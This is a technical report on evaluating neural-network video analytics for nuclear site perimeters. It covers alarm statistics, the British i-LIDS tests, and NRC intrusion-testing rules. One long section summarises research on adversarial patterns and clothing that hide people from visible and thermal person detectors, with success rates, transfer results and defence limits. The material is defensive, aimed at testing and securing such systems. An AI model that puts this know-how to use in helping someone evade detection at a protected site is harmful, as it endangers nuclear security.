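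A tracker then links the boxes from separate frames into one moving object, commonly with a Kalman filter, as DMA does with its hits. The system raises an alarm if the track meets set rules. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrusion by four conditions: the object belongs to a class that the site does not permit, it is moving, the centre of its box is inside the protected area, and the site is under protection at that time. Some systems add rules, such as a minimum size, at least three frames of tracking, or two seconds of movement towards the target.

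Requiring detections in several consecutive frames removes brief errors, but it also makes a detector's weaknesses worse. For example, a system might examine five frames a second and raise an alarm only after detecting a person in three consecutive frames. If the detector recognises a walking person in 90% of frames, and its misses are independent, the chance of an alarm within two seconds is more than 99%. If it recognises a crawling person in only 30% of frames, the chance is about 16%. A crawler moves more slowly and stays in view longer, which raises the chance to roughly 60% after ten seconds. Real misses are less independent, though, because a detector that fails to recognise a posture in one frame will probably fail in the next.

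The confidence threshold works like the threshold on a microwave sensor. At a low setting, the network detects more people who are distant, partly hidden or in poor light, but it also misclassifies more signposts and animals as people. According to Lohani and colleagues, installers usually set these thresholds by hand at the site, and manufacturers keep their final filtering steps confidential. Two sites with the same product may therefore have quite different chances of detecting an intruder, and test results from one are of little use in judging the other unless the settings match.

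### What the British tests measured

The best-documented independent tests of video analytics used i-LIDS, which the British government introduced in 2006. According to the Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), the scenario closest to a nuclear perimeter was a sterile zone between two security fences, where actors staged the intrusions. Manufacturers received two sets of footage for development and their own testing, each about 24 hours long. The government kept a third set private and used it to test the systems manufacturers submitted.

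A system had ten seconds from the start of each intrusion to raise an alarm. That is generous for a narrow perimeter, since a runner at the NRC's speed covers 50 metres in that time. But the test was strict about later alarms, which counted as false even if the intruder was still in the picture.

The final score combined recall, the share of intrusions that caused an alarm in time, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct:

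F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

For live alarms, Lohani and colleagues give β as 0.81, and any value below 1 favours precision. A system that caught 95% of intruders but raised false alarms half the time would score 0.62. One that caught only 60% of intruders, but whose alarms were 95% correct, would score 0.77. Manufacturers needed 0.7 on the public test footage to enter the trial, so only the second system would qualify. The Home Office set a considerably higher standard for approval, but the formula still gave less weight to missed intruders than a nuclear site would want.

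Precision also depends on how many intrusions the footage contains. In the public test set, one of the two camera views has 113 intrusions in about ten and a half hours. A system that caught all of them with a precision of 95% would raise about six false alarms, or nearly 14 a day. The footage deliberately includes many difficulties, so a quiet site would probably have fewer false alarms, but a high score is not evidence that a system meets the NRC's goals for nuisance and false alarms. Showing that it does requires much longer recordings. *Small biz, Sandia team on video content analytics* (Route Fifty, 2015) describes a project in which Sandia helped a small company test its video analytics against weather, birds and plastic bags, and quotes the project's Furgal as saying that the work meant observing each system "for many months".

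Vendors' claims usually come with less detail. In 2012, the manufacturer SightLogix advertised "100% video analytics accuracy" after an evaluation for US airport security. IPVM's *100% Video Analytics Accuracy?* (2012) called the claim bold. A perfect percentage means little without the number of attempts, the weather, and the number of nuisance alarms over the same period. Dubal and colleagues claim that their company's models are considerably more accurate when trained on footage from the customer's site. This is plausible for fixed cameras, but their customers included classrooms and a community centre, where the task differs from finding a crawling intruder at night.

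The British programme no longer exists. The Centre for Applied Science and Technology stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, according to its *Imagery library for intelligent detection systems*, but commercial evaluations continued. BRE Group, the company that ran those evaluations, announced the programme's closure in a notice titled *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, along with a consultation on a replacement that was open until April 2025. In February 2026 the International Electrotechnical Commission published an international standard for testing and grading video analytics as part 6 of *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*. The standard's British catalogue entry lists nuclear power plant safety among its subjects, but this does not mean that any nuclear regulator has adopted the standard.

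### Failure without an attacker

Lohani and colleagues compared two systems on the i-LIDS footage. Some of the team worked for Foxstream, which sells video analytics, and one of the systems was the team's own, so the comparison is not fully independent. The reasons for the systems' errors are more informative than their ranking.

The first system used YOLO v2, a common detector, trained on a public set of photographs in which, according to the team, everyone was standing. It missed intruders who crawled, rolled or dragged themselves along the ground, even though they wore nothing designed to deceive a detector. It detected many of them only when they stood up, which still counted as a success under the i-LIDS rules if it happened within ten seconds. The system also mistook an upright signboard for a person, and it often lost track of an intruder and then detected the same person again, which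 produced repeated alarms for one event.

The other system was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It was trained only on footage without intrusions, so it did not need the scarce examples of them. This training meant that it rebuilt unusual scenes badly, and a large error triggered the alarm. It reacted faster than the YOLO system and could in principle detect kinds of intruder that nobody had labelled. But birds, flickering lights and sudden changes in brightness were also unusual enough to cause false alarms, and the system missed people who were far away or whose clothing resembled the background.

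Weather affects images differently depending on the camera. Rain appears as thick streaks on cameras with infrared lamps, and the lamps attract insects and spiders. Thermal cameras need no light and cope better with weather, but a person is almost invisible against ground or a wall that is near body temperature. Results from testing thermal cameras in winter may therefore not hold on a summer evening. *Fusion of Heterogenous Sensor Data in Border Surveillance* also warns of false detections in low light, rain and fog.

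i-LIDS reveals little about how well a system copes with a new camera position, because its fence footage has only two views. Manufacturers could also tune a separate channel for each view before the government's trial. Lohani and colleagues regard this as a major limitation, since a network can learn the particular scene. For a nuclear site, it means that moving a camera, replacing a lens or building a new fence behind the zone may call for fresh tests.

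Retraining on recent footage is the obvious remedy, but it replaces the classifier that the site tested with a different one. The labels are also very uneven, because real intrusions are so rare that the operators' records contain many examples of nuisance alarms, such as those caused by rabbits, and almost no examples of intruders for the network to train on.

### Staged and synthetic intruders

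Sites already stage intrusions in their weekly zone tests. Recordings of these tests would give the network examples of people on the site's own cameras in every season, with the time and place of each test already known. But the same few security staff would appear repeatedly, probably crossing in convenient places and in similar ways. The i-LIDS actors were more varied, with ladders and several ways of crossing the ground, but they too performed only scripted attacks.

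Synthetic images can add variety with less effort. For *PDIWS*, Nguyen, Le and Hoang (2023) photographed men with a thermal camera as they crept, crawled, stooped, climbed or strolled. They cut out the figures, adjusted each one's brightness to the temperature range of its background, and blended them into 50 backgrounds such as parks, offices and school gates. This gave them 2,000 images for training and 500 for testing.

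Their best detector reached a mean average precision of 95.5%, which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the five postures. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The detector scored 98.7% on crawling figures, whereas the YOLO system had trouble on i-LIDS. This suggests that networks miss crawling people largely because their training pictures contain so few of them.

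However, the test images were also synthetic, and the detector may have learned to rely on traces of blending that real video lacks. Each of the 50 backgrounds appears in about 50 of the 2,500 images on average, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they kept any backgrounds out of training. The detectors still missed figures whose temperature matched the background. The labels would also need to change for a nuclear fence, because the system treats only the first four postures as signs of an intruder, while the NRC's guide also covers walking and running.

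A convincing test would compare a detector trained with the artificial images to one trained without them, using staged intrusions at a site absent from both sets of training data. Even a clear improvement would mean only that the detector misses fewer intruders. Images of artificial people cannot be used to estimate how often a network will raise false alarms for local birds, headlights and drifting snow, so a site would still need months of ordinary recordings.

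### Use at nuclear sites

No nuclear operator appears to have said publicly that it uses a neural network to judge alarm video. Operators seldom describe their security equipment, so this is only weak evidence that none does. The reactor pilots with DMA tested sensor fusion, and Sandia does not seem to have published a trial of its 2018 filter at a working plant. Some research has addressed the industry directly. Lohani and colleagues list a system by Kim and Lim, published in *Annals of Nuclear Energy* in 2018, that combined visible and thermal cameras with a neural network.

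For *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) collected the views of 15 specialists at four US national laboratories. A majority chose physical security monitoring, including video surveillance and alarm assessment, as a priority for AI. One specialist had led tests of several vendors' video analytics against simulated intrusions at a perimeter with sensors and cameras. The paper gives no results from these tests, but the specialist warned that comparing the products' rates of correct and false detections required a careful method. Some specialists also advised against extensive training for other countries before operational use of AI was established, which suggests that even those who favoured the technology did not yet regard it as routine.

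## Patterns and clothing that hide people from detectors

The YOLO system missed crawling intruders in the i-LIDS footage even though they wore nothing designed to hide them from it. An adversary who knows that a neural network analyzes the video could also wear a pattern designed to make the network miss him. Such a pattern is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong answer. Since 2019, researchers have tested printed boards and whole outfits with such patterns against YOLO and other common detectors.

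### Why a picture can be optimised against a detector

Training a network relies on calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would affect its error. Someone with a copy of the trained network can use the same method to calculate how a small change in each pixel of a picture would affect the score for "person", then adjust the pixels to lower that score.

A simplified example shows why this is so effective. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Changing one pixel by 1% of its range moves the score by only 0.0001. If all 10,000 changes push the score the same way, it moves by 1. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. A real network is far more complicated, but for small changes it behaves roughly like a weighted sum. A designed pattern can therefore move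 the score much more than a merely garish one, and a good experiment compares the two.

A person wearing a pattern can change only part of the image and cannot control the light or the camera's position. Researchers therefore look for patterns that lower the detection score across many pictures and simulated conditions, which is harder than causing an error with a single altered image file.

### The 2019 experiment

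Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a pattern against YOLOv2, a detector whose weights they had. They digitally added it to the people in a public set of pedestrian photographs. Recall, the share of people the detector still found, fell from 100% to 26% with the pattern and to 87% with random noise in its place. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for about 13 points of the 74-point fall, and the pattern's design accounts for the other 61.

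The starting figure is 100% because Thys and colleagues treated the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers, which leaves out anyone it missed in them. They also filmed people holding a printed version of the pattern. It generally seemed to work when held in the right position, but they did not measure how often. The pattern worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture. The experiment showed that the attack was possible, but the measured fall from 100% applies only to still photographs and a model known to the attacker.

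### From boards to clothing and thermal cameras

A flat board works mainly from the front, so later researchers designed clothing that covers more of the body. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning in a full circle for *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed their cameras well above head height, where surveillance cameras usually are, for *AdvSerial*.

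A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern designed in colour does not carry over to its image. However, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that looks ordinary to the eye but hides the wearer from a thermal detector. A second team with the same lead author attacked detectors that use both visible-light and thermal cameras, in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). In all four of these physical tests, the attackers knew the detector.

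| Camera | Detector | Conditions | How often the detector missed the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | Faster R-CNN | Two people, 4 metres, full circle | 96% |
| Visible light, mounted 3 or 5 metres up | YOLOv5n | Ten videos, six kinds of movement | 64% to 92%, depending on movement |
| Thermal | YOLOv9 | Full circle, indoors and outdoors | 80% indoors, 77% outdoors |
| Visible and thermal together | Four ways of combining the two | Full circle, several distances | 71% on average |

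A miss means the detector drew no box that both had high enough confidence and overlapped the person enough. In the test with raised cameras, the same detector found people in ordinary clothes every time. In the thermal study, a random control that disturbed the heat image without a deliberate design still hid the wearer 27% of the time indoors and 23% outdoors. Most of the effect therefore came from the design.

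The samples are small. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 128 frames, but neighbouring frames of one turning person are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than 128 independent images would. The subjects were two men of similar age, both fairly tall, so the test provides little evidence about how the result would vary with build or gait.

Vehicle detectors have the same weakness. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests of patterned cars, mostly in a driving simulator, against a known YOLOv3 detector with the camera at elevations of up to 60 degrees. The attack worked better from higher up, where fewer of the car's other recognisable features are visible. If the result holds outside the simulator, it would matter for a camera on a pole above a vehicle gate.

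### Distance and light

Distance blurs the detail in a pattern, so the effect should fade as the wearer moves away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six life-size cardboard figures at 2 to 9 metres, turned up to 45 degrees to either side. The patterns, designed against YOLOv2, tended to weaken with distance, but with large jumps between neighbouring positions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) photographed 30 patterns in 540 frames, at angles of up to 90 degrees. Average precision for people recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, with the strongest effect at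 1 to 1.5 metres. These distances are short compared with a perimeter zone, which can be 100 metres long.

Distance also makes people harder to detect. Huang and colleagues recorded a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away, and the scores from two older YOLO versions mostly stayed below the detection threshold over the whole range. Faster R-CNN worked fairly well close up and failed further away, the opposite of what the other experiments would suggest. Detection probably depends on how many pixels the person fills. A long lens at 50 metres can give as large a picture as a wide one at 5, so results in metres are of little use for judging a fence camera unless the lens and resolution are known.

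Darkness helps the attacker. Zheng and colleagues found that patterns became less effective as the light increased. In the walking test, poor light cut 2 to 5 metres from the range at which YOLO and the other detectors reliably detected people in ordinary clothes, and the pattern shortened it further.

### Movement and many frames

A moving body folds the clothing and hides parts of it. In the videos from raised cameras, the detector found a walking person in 36% of frames, a standing person in 9%, and a sneaking person in 8%. The clothing also worked less well from some angles behind the wearer. When Bagley and colleagues replaced the cardboard figures with real people, their patterns failed in most of the positions where the person had turned or shifted.

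An alarm rarely depends on one frame, and the rule for combining frames can matter as much as the detector. The system described earlier examines five frames a second and needs three detections in a row. If misses were independent, a walker detected in 36% of frames would set off an alarm within ten seconds about 80% of the time, and the sneaking person would do so about 2% of the time. If any three detections within ten seconds were enough, the sneaking person's chance of setting off an alarm would rise to roughly 74%, but stray detections would cause more false alarms. These figures are optimistic, because Huang and colleagues designed their clothing to produce long runs of misses.

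They also simulated the effect on software that tracks people between frames. ByteTrack and DeepSORT, which link the detector's boxes, failed in 89% and 57% of cases, compared with 8% without the clothing. The failure rate of QDTrack, which compares appearance over time, rose from 15% to 29%. SiamRPN++ follows a chosen patch of the image without using a person detector, and its failure rate rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. But it could only follow an intruder whom something else, such as a radar, had already found, so it could not raise the first alarm.

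*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes five stages of testing, from digital images of a single model up to video from several kinds of sensor. Most of the papers it reviews cover only the early stages. The survey also includes attacks that create false detections of people. At a nuclear site, these would add to the nuisance alarms and could distract the operator from a real alarm.

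### Detectors the attacker does not know

An outside adversary will rarely have a copy of the site's software, but he can design a pattern against a similar detector and hope it also works on the site's. Bagley and colleagues measured this kind of transfer on digital images, using one pattern designed for YOLOv2. On the unaltered images, every detector had an average precision of 100%.

| Detector | Average precision with the designed pattern | With a random pattern |
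|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (known to the attacker) | 22% | 92% |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 27% | 92% |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 78% | 88% |
| Faster R-CNN | 69% | 95% |
| DETR | 49% | 78% |

The pattern was almost as damaging to the smallest YOLOv5 as to the model it was made for, but against the largest version it did only 10 points more damage than a random pattern. It did more damage to DETR, which has a very different design, than to the largest YOLOv5, so model family alone evidently does not determine how well the pattern works. Bagley and colleagues also tried unknown detectors in physical tests, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other teams also leave out their failures, the published record makes these attacks look more dependable than they are.

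A pattern designed to fool one detector transfers more easily to another if the two are closely related. Zhang and colleagues designed clothes to fool two specially defended versions of Faster R-CNN, and the clothes still hid the wearer from the ordinary version in 68% and 78% of frames. Shared training data probably helps as well. One of the 2019 patterns worked partly by making the network detect a teddy bear, so Thys and colleagues expected it to transfer less well to detectors that had not been trained to recognize teddy bears. Attackers can also design a pattern against several models at once, and both of the 2026 teams led by Zhu report that this improved transfer to detectors they had not used in the design.

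Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection, because many detectors start from the same few public networks and photograph collections. An adversary may need only a good guess about which network a supplier adapted.

### Defences and their measured limits

In adversarial training, developers add deceptive examples to the training pictures so that the network learns to classify them correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' physical test, clothes designed for the ordinary Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from it in 96% of frames, but from an adversarially trained version in only 5%. When the team designed clothes against that version, the figure rose to 77%. A single outfit designed against three versions together had a success rate of at least 65% against each of the nine defences in the test.

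This version had learned from faint disturbances spread over whole images, so training on patterned clothing might work better. It also had weaker results at longer distances, which matters at a fence. Zhang and colleagues attribute those results to trouble with small objects.

Another approach is to find the suspicious pattern and remove it before the image reaches the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on digital images, and the best raised average precision from 31% to 77%. Another defence that performed nearly as well took about 30 seconds per image, and a runner would have left the zone long before then. In physical tests, that second defence also tended to mistake people for patterns and remove them, which would help an intruder.

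How well such defences work depends heavily on the patterns they were trained on. NAPGuard, a network trained to find such patterns, flagged 378 of 525 photographs of one older design but only one of 525 photographs of the clothing by Huang and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' test, neither NAPGuard nor a similar defence changed the success rate of any of the four outfits. Retraining on a wider collection of patterns helps some defences more than others. On one unfamiliar design, it raised average precision from 4% to 71% for one defence, but only from 18% to 22% for another.

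A defence should also be tested against attackers who know about it. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that with its method of removing patterns, the YOLOv3 detector had an average precision above 90% under one attack adapted to the defence and above 84% under another. But these attacks were weak, since YOLOv3 scored about 76% against them with no defence. The test also used only digital images. A few methods offer a mathematical guarantee, but only if the patterns stay within set limits on size and number. Clothing that covers most of the body could easily exceed those limits.

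Older motion detectors should still detect someone wearing this clothing. It lowers a network's score for "person", but the wearer still changes the picture as he moves. None of these experiments tested motion detection, however, and using it again would bring back the alarms from shadows and leaves.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between a visible and a thermal camera, which rely on different physics, as a warning sign. That should catch clothing designed for only one of them. However, clothing designed for both cameras hid the wearer from both in most physical tests, even when a separate network judged each picture. The success rate was lower than the 99.6% achieved in simulation, but a second camera is clearly not a full defence.

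Radar differs more from a camera, and these outfits are not designed to affect its signal. Lidar also differs from a camera, but the thermal study by Zhu and colleagues cites experiments in which specially shaped objects fooled the neural networks that interpret lidar for cars. The protection these sensors offer therefore depends on both their physics and the software that interprets their signals.

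### What follows for a nuclear perimeter

None of these experiments used a nuclear perimeter system, so their success rates cannot serve as estimates for a nuclear site, which would have different cameras, longer distances, its own thresholds and usually a second type of sensor. The lack of public tests on nuclear perimeter systems also does not suggest that a site would resist the attack.

How much the clothing matters depends mainly on what the network is allowed to do. If it only marks people on the operator's screen, the operator can still see a person it misses. If it can dismiss an alarm before anyone looks, as in the filter that Sandia proposed in 2018, an outfit that hides the wearer from it could cancel a correct alarm from a microwave sensor or radar. The same would happen under a rule that requires both radar and camera to detect an intruder. It would be safer to let the network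 add alarms or raise their priority, but never remove an alarm from another sensor. The site would then lose much of the expected reduction in nuisance alarms.

A site that wants to use the filter would need to test it against people who have a copy of the model and time to design patterns and clothing to defeat it. The same people should also cross in ordinary clothes and in a random pattern, by day and at night, and the test should count alarms instead of frames. Sandia's vulnerability assessment of DMA could include such a trial, since the assessment's attackers learn how the software works and one of DMA's sensors is a thermal imager.

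## What thirty successful intrusion tests prove

Testers in the United States usually check a perimeter sensor with 30 staged intrusions, and the sensor must raise an alarm every time. This test comes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.44, which sets a goal of 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence and describes a test that NRC staff will accept as evidence. The testers find the weakest spot in a zone and cross it 30 times, mixing the approaches that could work there, such as walking, running, crawling and rolling.

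In the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* of June 2020, staff called the guide technically out of date, partly because newer technologies need different testing and acceptance methods. But the NRC kept the thirty-test rule in its 2023 draft revision. A learned sensor would therefore be tested under a rule from the era of microwave and taut-wire sensors.

### Where the number comes from

Suppose a sensor senses 90% of intruders, and each crossing is independent of the others. The chance that it senses 30 in a row is

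0.9³⁰ = 0.042

or about one in 24. A worse sensor has a smaller chance. Fewer than 5% of sensors with a true probability of 90% or less would pass, and in that sense thirty successes support 90% at 95% confidence. (Twenty-nine would just do, since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.) The 95% describes how seldom the test passes a poor sensor. It is not the chance that a particular sensor is good, which would also depend on how many poor ones arrive for testing.

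The same calculation gives a lower bound for any result, the lowest true probability that the result leaves plausible. After n successes in n tests, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.05 to the power 1/n. The formula is longer when there are misses but works the same way.

| Result | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 11 of 11 | 76% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 35 of 35 | 92% |
| 39 of 40 | 89% |
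| 48 of 50 | 88% |
| 50 of 52 | 88% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Russell gives 92% for each gait in Sandia's desert test, which is the lower confidence bound for 35 detections in 35 attempts. Showing 99% for a single zone would take 299 straight detections, about ten times as many as the NRC's test requires.

The table includes 39 of 40 and 48 of 50 because the NRC accepts them too. If the sensor misses one of the first 30 crossings and technicians find nothing wrong with it, the testers may make ten more, and 39 of 40 is then a pass. The NRC's table extends this to 48 of 50. Neither result supports a detection probability of 90% at 95% confidence, and the extra crossings raise a sensor's overall chance of passing. The next table treats the whole sequence of up to 50 crossings as one procedure and assumes that technicians never find a fault.

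| True probability of sensing | Chance of 30 of 30 | Chance of passing at 30, 40 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 90% | 4% | 14% |
| 95% | 21% | 57% |
| 99% | 74% | 99% |

A sensor with a true detection probability of 90% passes 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% that the stated confidence implies. The leniency is understandable, since a sensor at 95%, well above the goal, would fail the strict version four times out of five. Testers could allow for bad luck and keep 95% confidence by fixing the number of crossings in advance and accepting one miss in 46, or two in 61.

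Under the NRC's other testing scheme, a site replaces the simple weekly walk test with one serious attempt a week to cross each zone undetected at its weakest spot. If the sensor detects at least 50 of the 52 attempts in a year, the site can skip the larger performance tests, except after repairs and outages. After three misses, the count starts again. The bound for 50 of 52 is only about 88%, but the attempts are spread over every season, while thirty crossings may all happen in one afternoon. The scheme also needs fewer crossings. A perimeter with 20 zones needs 1,040 a year, compared with 2,240 for weekly walk tests plus two rounds of thirty per zone.

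### Passing on an average

Testing a mixture of approaches can hide a sensor's weakness against one of them. Suppose the testers use five approaches six times each, and the sensor detects 70% of crawlers and every other intruder. Its average is 94%, which is above the goal. The sensor would detect all six crawlers, and so pass the test, about 12% of the time. Six detections in six attempts support a detection rate of only 61% for crawling, yet an adversary who knows about the weakness will crawl. The NRC advises repeating the hardest approach more often if the testers cannot give each the same number of attempts.

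Sandia's desert test was stronger in this respect, with 35 attempts for each gait. Pooling all 140 detections would raise the bound to 98%, but only for an intruder who chose his gait at random. The attempts also took place along different paths across a 100-metre front, so they are weak evidence about any one position. If two of the 35 paths had crossed a strip where the system sensed only half of intruders, it would still have had a one-in-four chance of detecting both attempts. The NRC's instruction to concentrate tests on the weakest spot avoids this problem, provided the testers know where that spot is.

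The number of tests also depends on the number of segments. DMA covers a site without dividing its perimeter, but Horowitz expects that the NRC would probably still want the perimeter tested segment by segment, because slope, soil, sunlight and wind vary around a site. A square site with 400-metre sides has 16 segments of 100 metres, so one round of thirty crossings in each comes to 480.

### How long a quiet recording has to be

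A similar calculation applies to nuisance alarms. If they occur at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance of recording none in T days is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on r of about 3/T. For Sandia's 28 hours, or 1.17 days, the bound is the 2.6 a day given earlier. Three days without an alarm would be enough to support the NRC's goal of one a day. A system that produces some nuisance alarms needs a longer test. For example, six alarms in 12 days would just support the goal, with an upper bound of 0.99 a day. The single alarm in Sandia's six-month test of 2015 rules out rates above roughly one every 39 days.

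The calculation assumes that alarms arrive independently, but bad weather makes them cluster. Suppose a site has ten stormy days a year, each producing 50 nuisance alarms, and no alarms on other days. The yearly average is 1.4 a day, which misses the goal. Yet if the storms are scattered at random, a three-day recording has a 92% chance of containing no alarms. The NRC's advice to collect data for the first year after installation handles this problem better than any formula. USACE (2023), the Army Corps of Engineers' guide specification for US military facilities, also includes an endurance test and requires testers to report false and nuisance alarm rates separately.

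A learned system needs such a recording made after its configuration is final. If its developers adjust it until it ignores every alarm in the recording, the resulting count of zero shows only that the adjustment worked. They need a new recording period to estimate the alarm rate.

### Conditions, adversaries and updates

The binomial bound holds for the conditions from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose fog covers a site one day in five, and a camera system detects everyone on clear days and no one in fog. Its true detection probability is 80%. Thirty tests on thirty randomly chosen days would almost certainly include a miss, since the chance that all thirty days are clear is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001. If the testers make all thirty crossings on one day, they sample the weather only once, and the system has an 80% chance of passing.

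The NRC recommends testing in bad weather and taking the segments in random order, so that none is always tested at the same time of day. It also expects testers to work out the most vulnerable place and approach beforehand. For a microwave link, an engineer can do this from the physics, because the beam may pass over a dip in the ground and leaves a gap beside the transmitter. Engineers have no comparable way to predict which combination of posture, clothing, background and light will make a neural network miss someone. Testers have to search for it, perhaps by making two or three crossings in each of many conditions, and then make the thirty crossings in the worst condition they found. The thirty should all be new, since a condition that looked bad in three attempts may just have been unlucky.

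A deeper problem is that thirty ordinary crossings mostly test the sensor against people who aren't trying to deceive it. The NRC presumes that adversaries are "determined and knowledgeable", and it expects a site's detection to address stealth, deceit and force. The detector that missed people in most frames when they wore patterned clothing had found them every time in ordinary clothes, so it might have passed any number of ordinary tests.

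Red teams, which look for ways to defeat a system, address this better, but their results must be read differently. If a fused sensor detects 45 of a red team's 50 attacks, the 90% is not a probability of sensing, because the attacks are not a random sample. The five misses may all come from one trick that works every time, and an adversary who knows that trick would face a probability of sensing near zero. It is more useful to report how much the team knew, how long it worked and which kinds of attack it tried. Once the team finds an attack that works, testers can repeat it thirty times to measure how reliably it succeeds. If the team finds no such attack, it has shown that the system withstands a certain amount of effort, which cannot easily be converted into a percentage.

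Software updates are the third problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The NRC requires new performance tests after repairs and after "inoperative states." The examples in its 1997 definitions concern loss of power and don't make clear whether installing new network weights also requires a test. It should, because retraining can improve average detection while making it worse for one intruder posture or one camera, and nobody can tell from the new weights where it got worse.

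Russell plans to repeat 11 baseline runs of each kind after any change to DMA. These runs are only a quick check, since 11 successes in 11 support a claimed detection probability of no more than 76%. If an update reduced the probability of sensing crawlers to 90%, all 11 runs would still succeed about a third of the time. Weekly tests would be slow to reveal the damage. If an update cut the probability in a zone to 70%, the third miss there would take ten weeks on average.

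A full retest of 20 zones takes 600 crossings, too many for a site to repeat for monthly updates. A site can reduce the number of live crossings by storing the raw sensor data from every staged crossing. It can then run the new version on all the recordings in an afternoon and inspect each crossing that the old version caught and the new one misses. The developers must not have used those recordings for training, or the comparison will overstate the new version's performance. Some live crossings remain necessary because replay cannot test a new camera or a changed sensor setting, which alter the data before the software receives them. A site can also reduce testing by accepting fewer updates, since it has little reason to accept a new version every month if the old one still meets the goal and has no known security fault.

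### A metal sphere in place of a crawler

It is also unclear whether the targets used in the baseline tests resemble real intruders. People walk and run across the zone, but a dragged aluminium sphere represents every other kind of intruder.

The sphere makes sense for radar because it gives more repeatable tests than a person, whose reflection changes with posture and heading. A radar cross-section expresses the strength of an object's reflection as an area. For a metal sphere much larger than the radar's wavelength, it is the area of the sphere's circular outline from every direction, here π × 0.152², or about 0.07 square metres. The sphere is a demanding target, even compared with a belly crawler. Russell estimates 0.3 square metres for a person on hands and knees and expects jumpers and rollers to reflect more than the sphere. A zone 40 metres wide is too wide to jump over anyway. The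 sphere is also more practical, because at the NRC's crawling speed one crossing of such a zone takes 22 minutes, and thirty would take eleven hours.

None of this applies to a camera with a classifier. The sphere has no limbs, clothes or body heat, so it cannot show how a network treats a crawling person. A network that correctly ignores a rolling ball might make the fused system look worse at detecting crawlers than it is. But if the radar alone provides enough evidence for an alarm, the test will succeed even if the network would have missed a real crawler, as the YOLO system often did on the i-LIDS footage. Thirty successful drags would therefore support a claim about the radar, and about the fusion algorithm when the radar has a clear view, but not about the video.

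Sandia's desert test used people for both kinds of crawling, so its 70 successes are better evidence about crawlers than any number of runs with the sphere. Testers who use the sphere should record each sensor's output separately so that they know which one produced the alarm. Even human testers don't fully match the NRC's goal, which refers to a person of 35 kilograms. Russell notes that people that light are hard to find for the intruder's role, so the testers will be larger. A larger person fills more of the picture, and success with adults does not establish that the network would recognise someone half their weight.

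### From a test result to a path analysis

The sensor's probability matters because it feeds into an estimate of whether the guards will arrive in time. EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a simple model that Sandia developed in the 1970s, makes this estimate for one path. For each place where an alarm could occur, it multiplies four probabilities and then adds the results:

probability of interruption = sum over all places of (no earlier detection × detection here × message reaches the guards × guards arrive in time)

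The last factor allows for delays and response times that vary. The earlier example, with detection probabilities of 0.72, 0.50 and 0.90 at the fence and the two doors, gave a 0.86 chance of timely detection with fixed times. The guards' margins were 90, 30 and −180 seconds. Suppose instead that these margins vary, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds at each place. Under a normal distribution, the guards then arrive in time after 82% of alarms at the fence, 62% at the outer door and 4% at the inner door. If every message gets through, the sum is

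(0.72 × 0.82) + (0.28 × 0.50 × 0.62) + (0.28 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.04) = 0.68

The fence's figure of 0.72 is the product of a 90% chance of sensing an intruder and an 80% chance of assessing the alarm correctly. Thirty successful tests support only the sensing figure, because the tester tells the alarm station beforehand and the operator has nothing to decide. A site would have to test assessment separately, with alarms that operators do not expect.

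Entering a sensing probability of 0.9 into the model and reporting only the result, 0.68, also hides how little the tests may have established. Thirty successes in thirty are compatible with a sensing probability of 100%, which would raise the result to 0.72. If only six of the thirty crossings were crawls, the tests support a sensing probability of at least 61% for a crawling intruder, and using 61% with the same delays lowers the result to 0.56. Reporting the range from 0.56 to 0.72 would show the site that crawling deserves more tests. The range still covers only sampling error, so an attack that the testers never tried could lead to a value well below it.

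### When one cause defeats two layers

Like the earlier calculation, EASI assumes that misses at successive places are independent. Two layers that each detect 90% of intruders then miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and together detect 99%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a single cause defeats both. They work as independent layers in the other 95% of cases, so the combined probability is

0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94

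The chance of a miss rises from 1% to 6%. If the measured 90% already includes failures from the common cause, the probability of detection is 0.95 instead of 0.94. A third layer with the same weakness would raise it only from 0.94 to 0.95, and further layers could not raise it above 0.95. Halving the chance of the common cause would raise it from 0.94 to 0.965.

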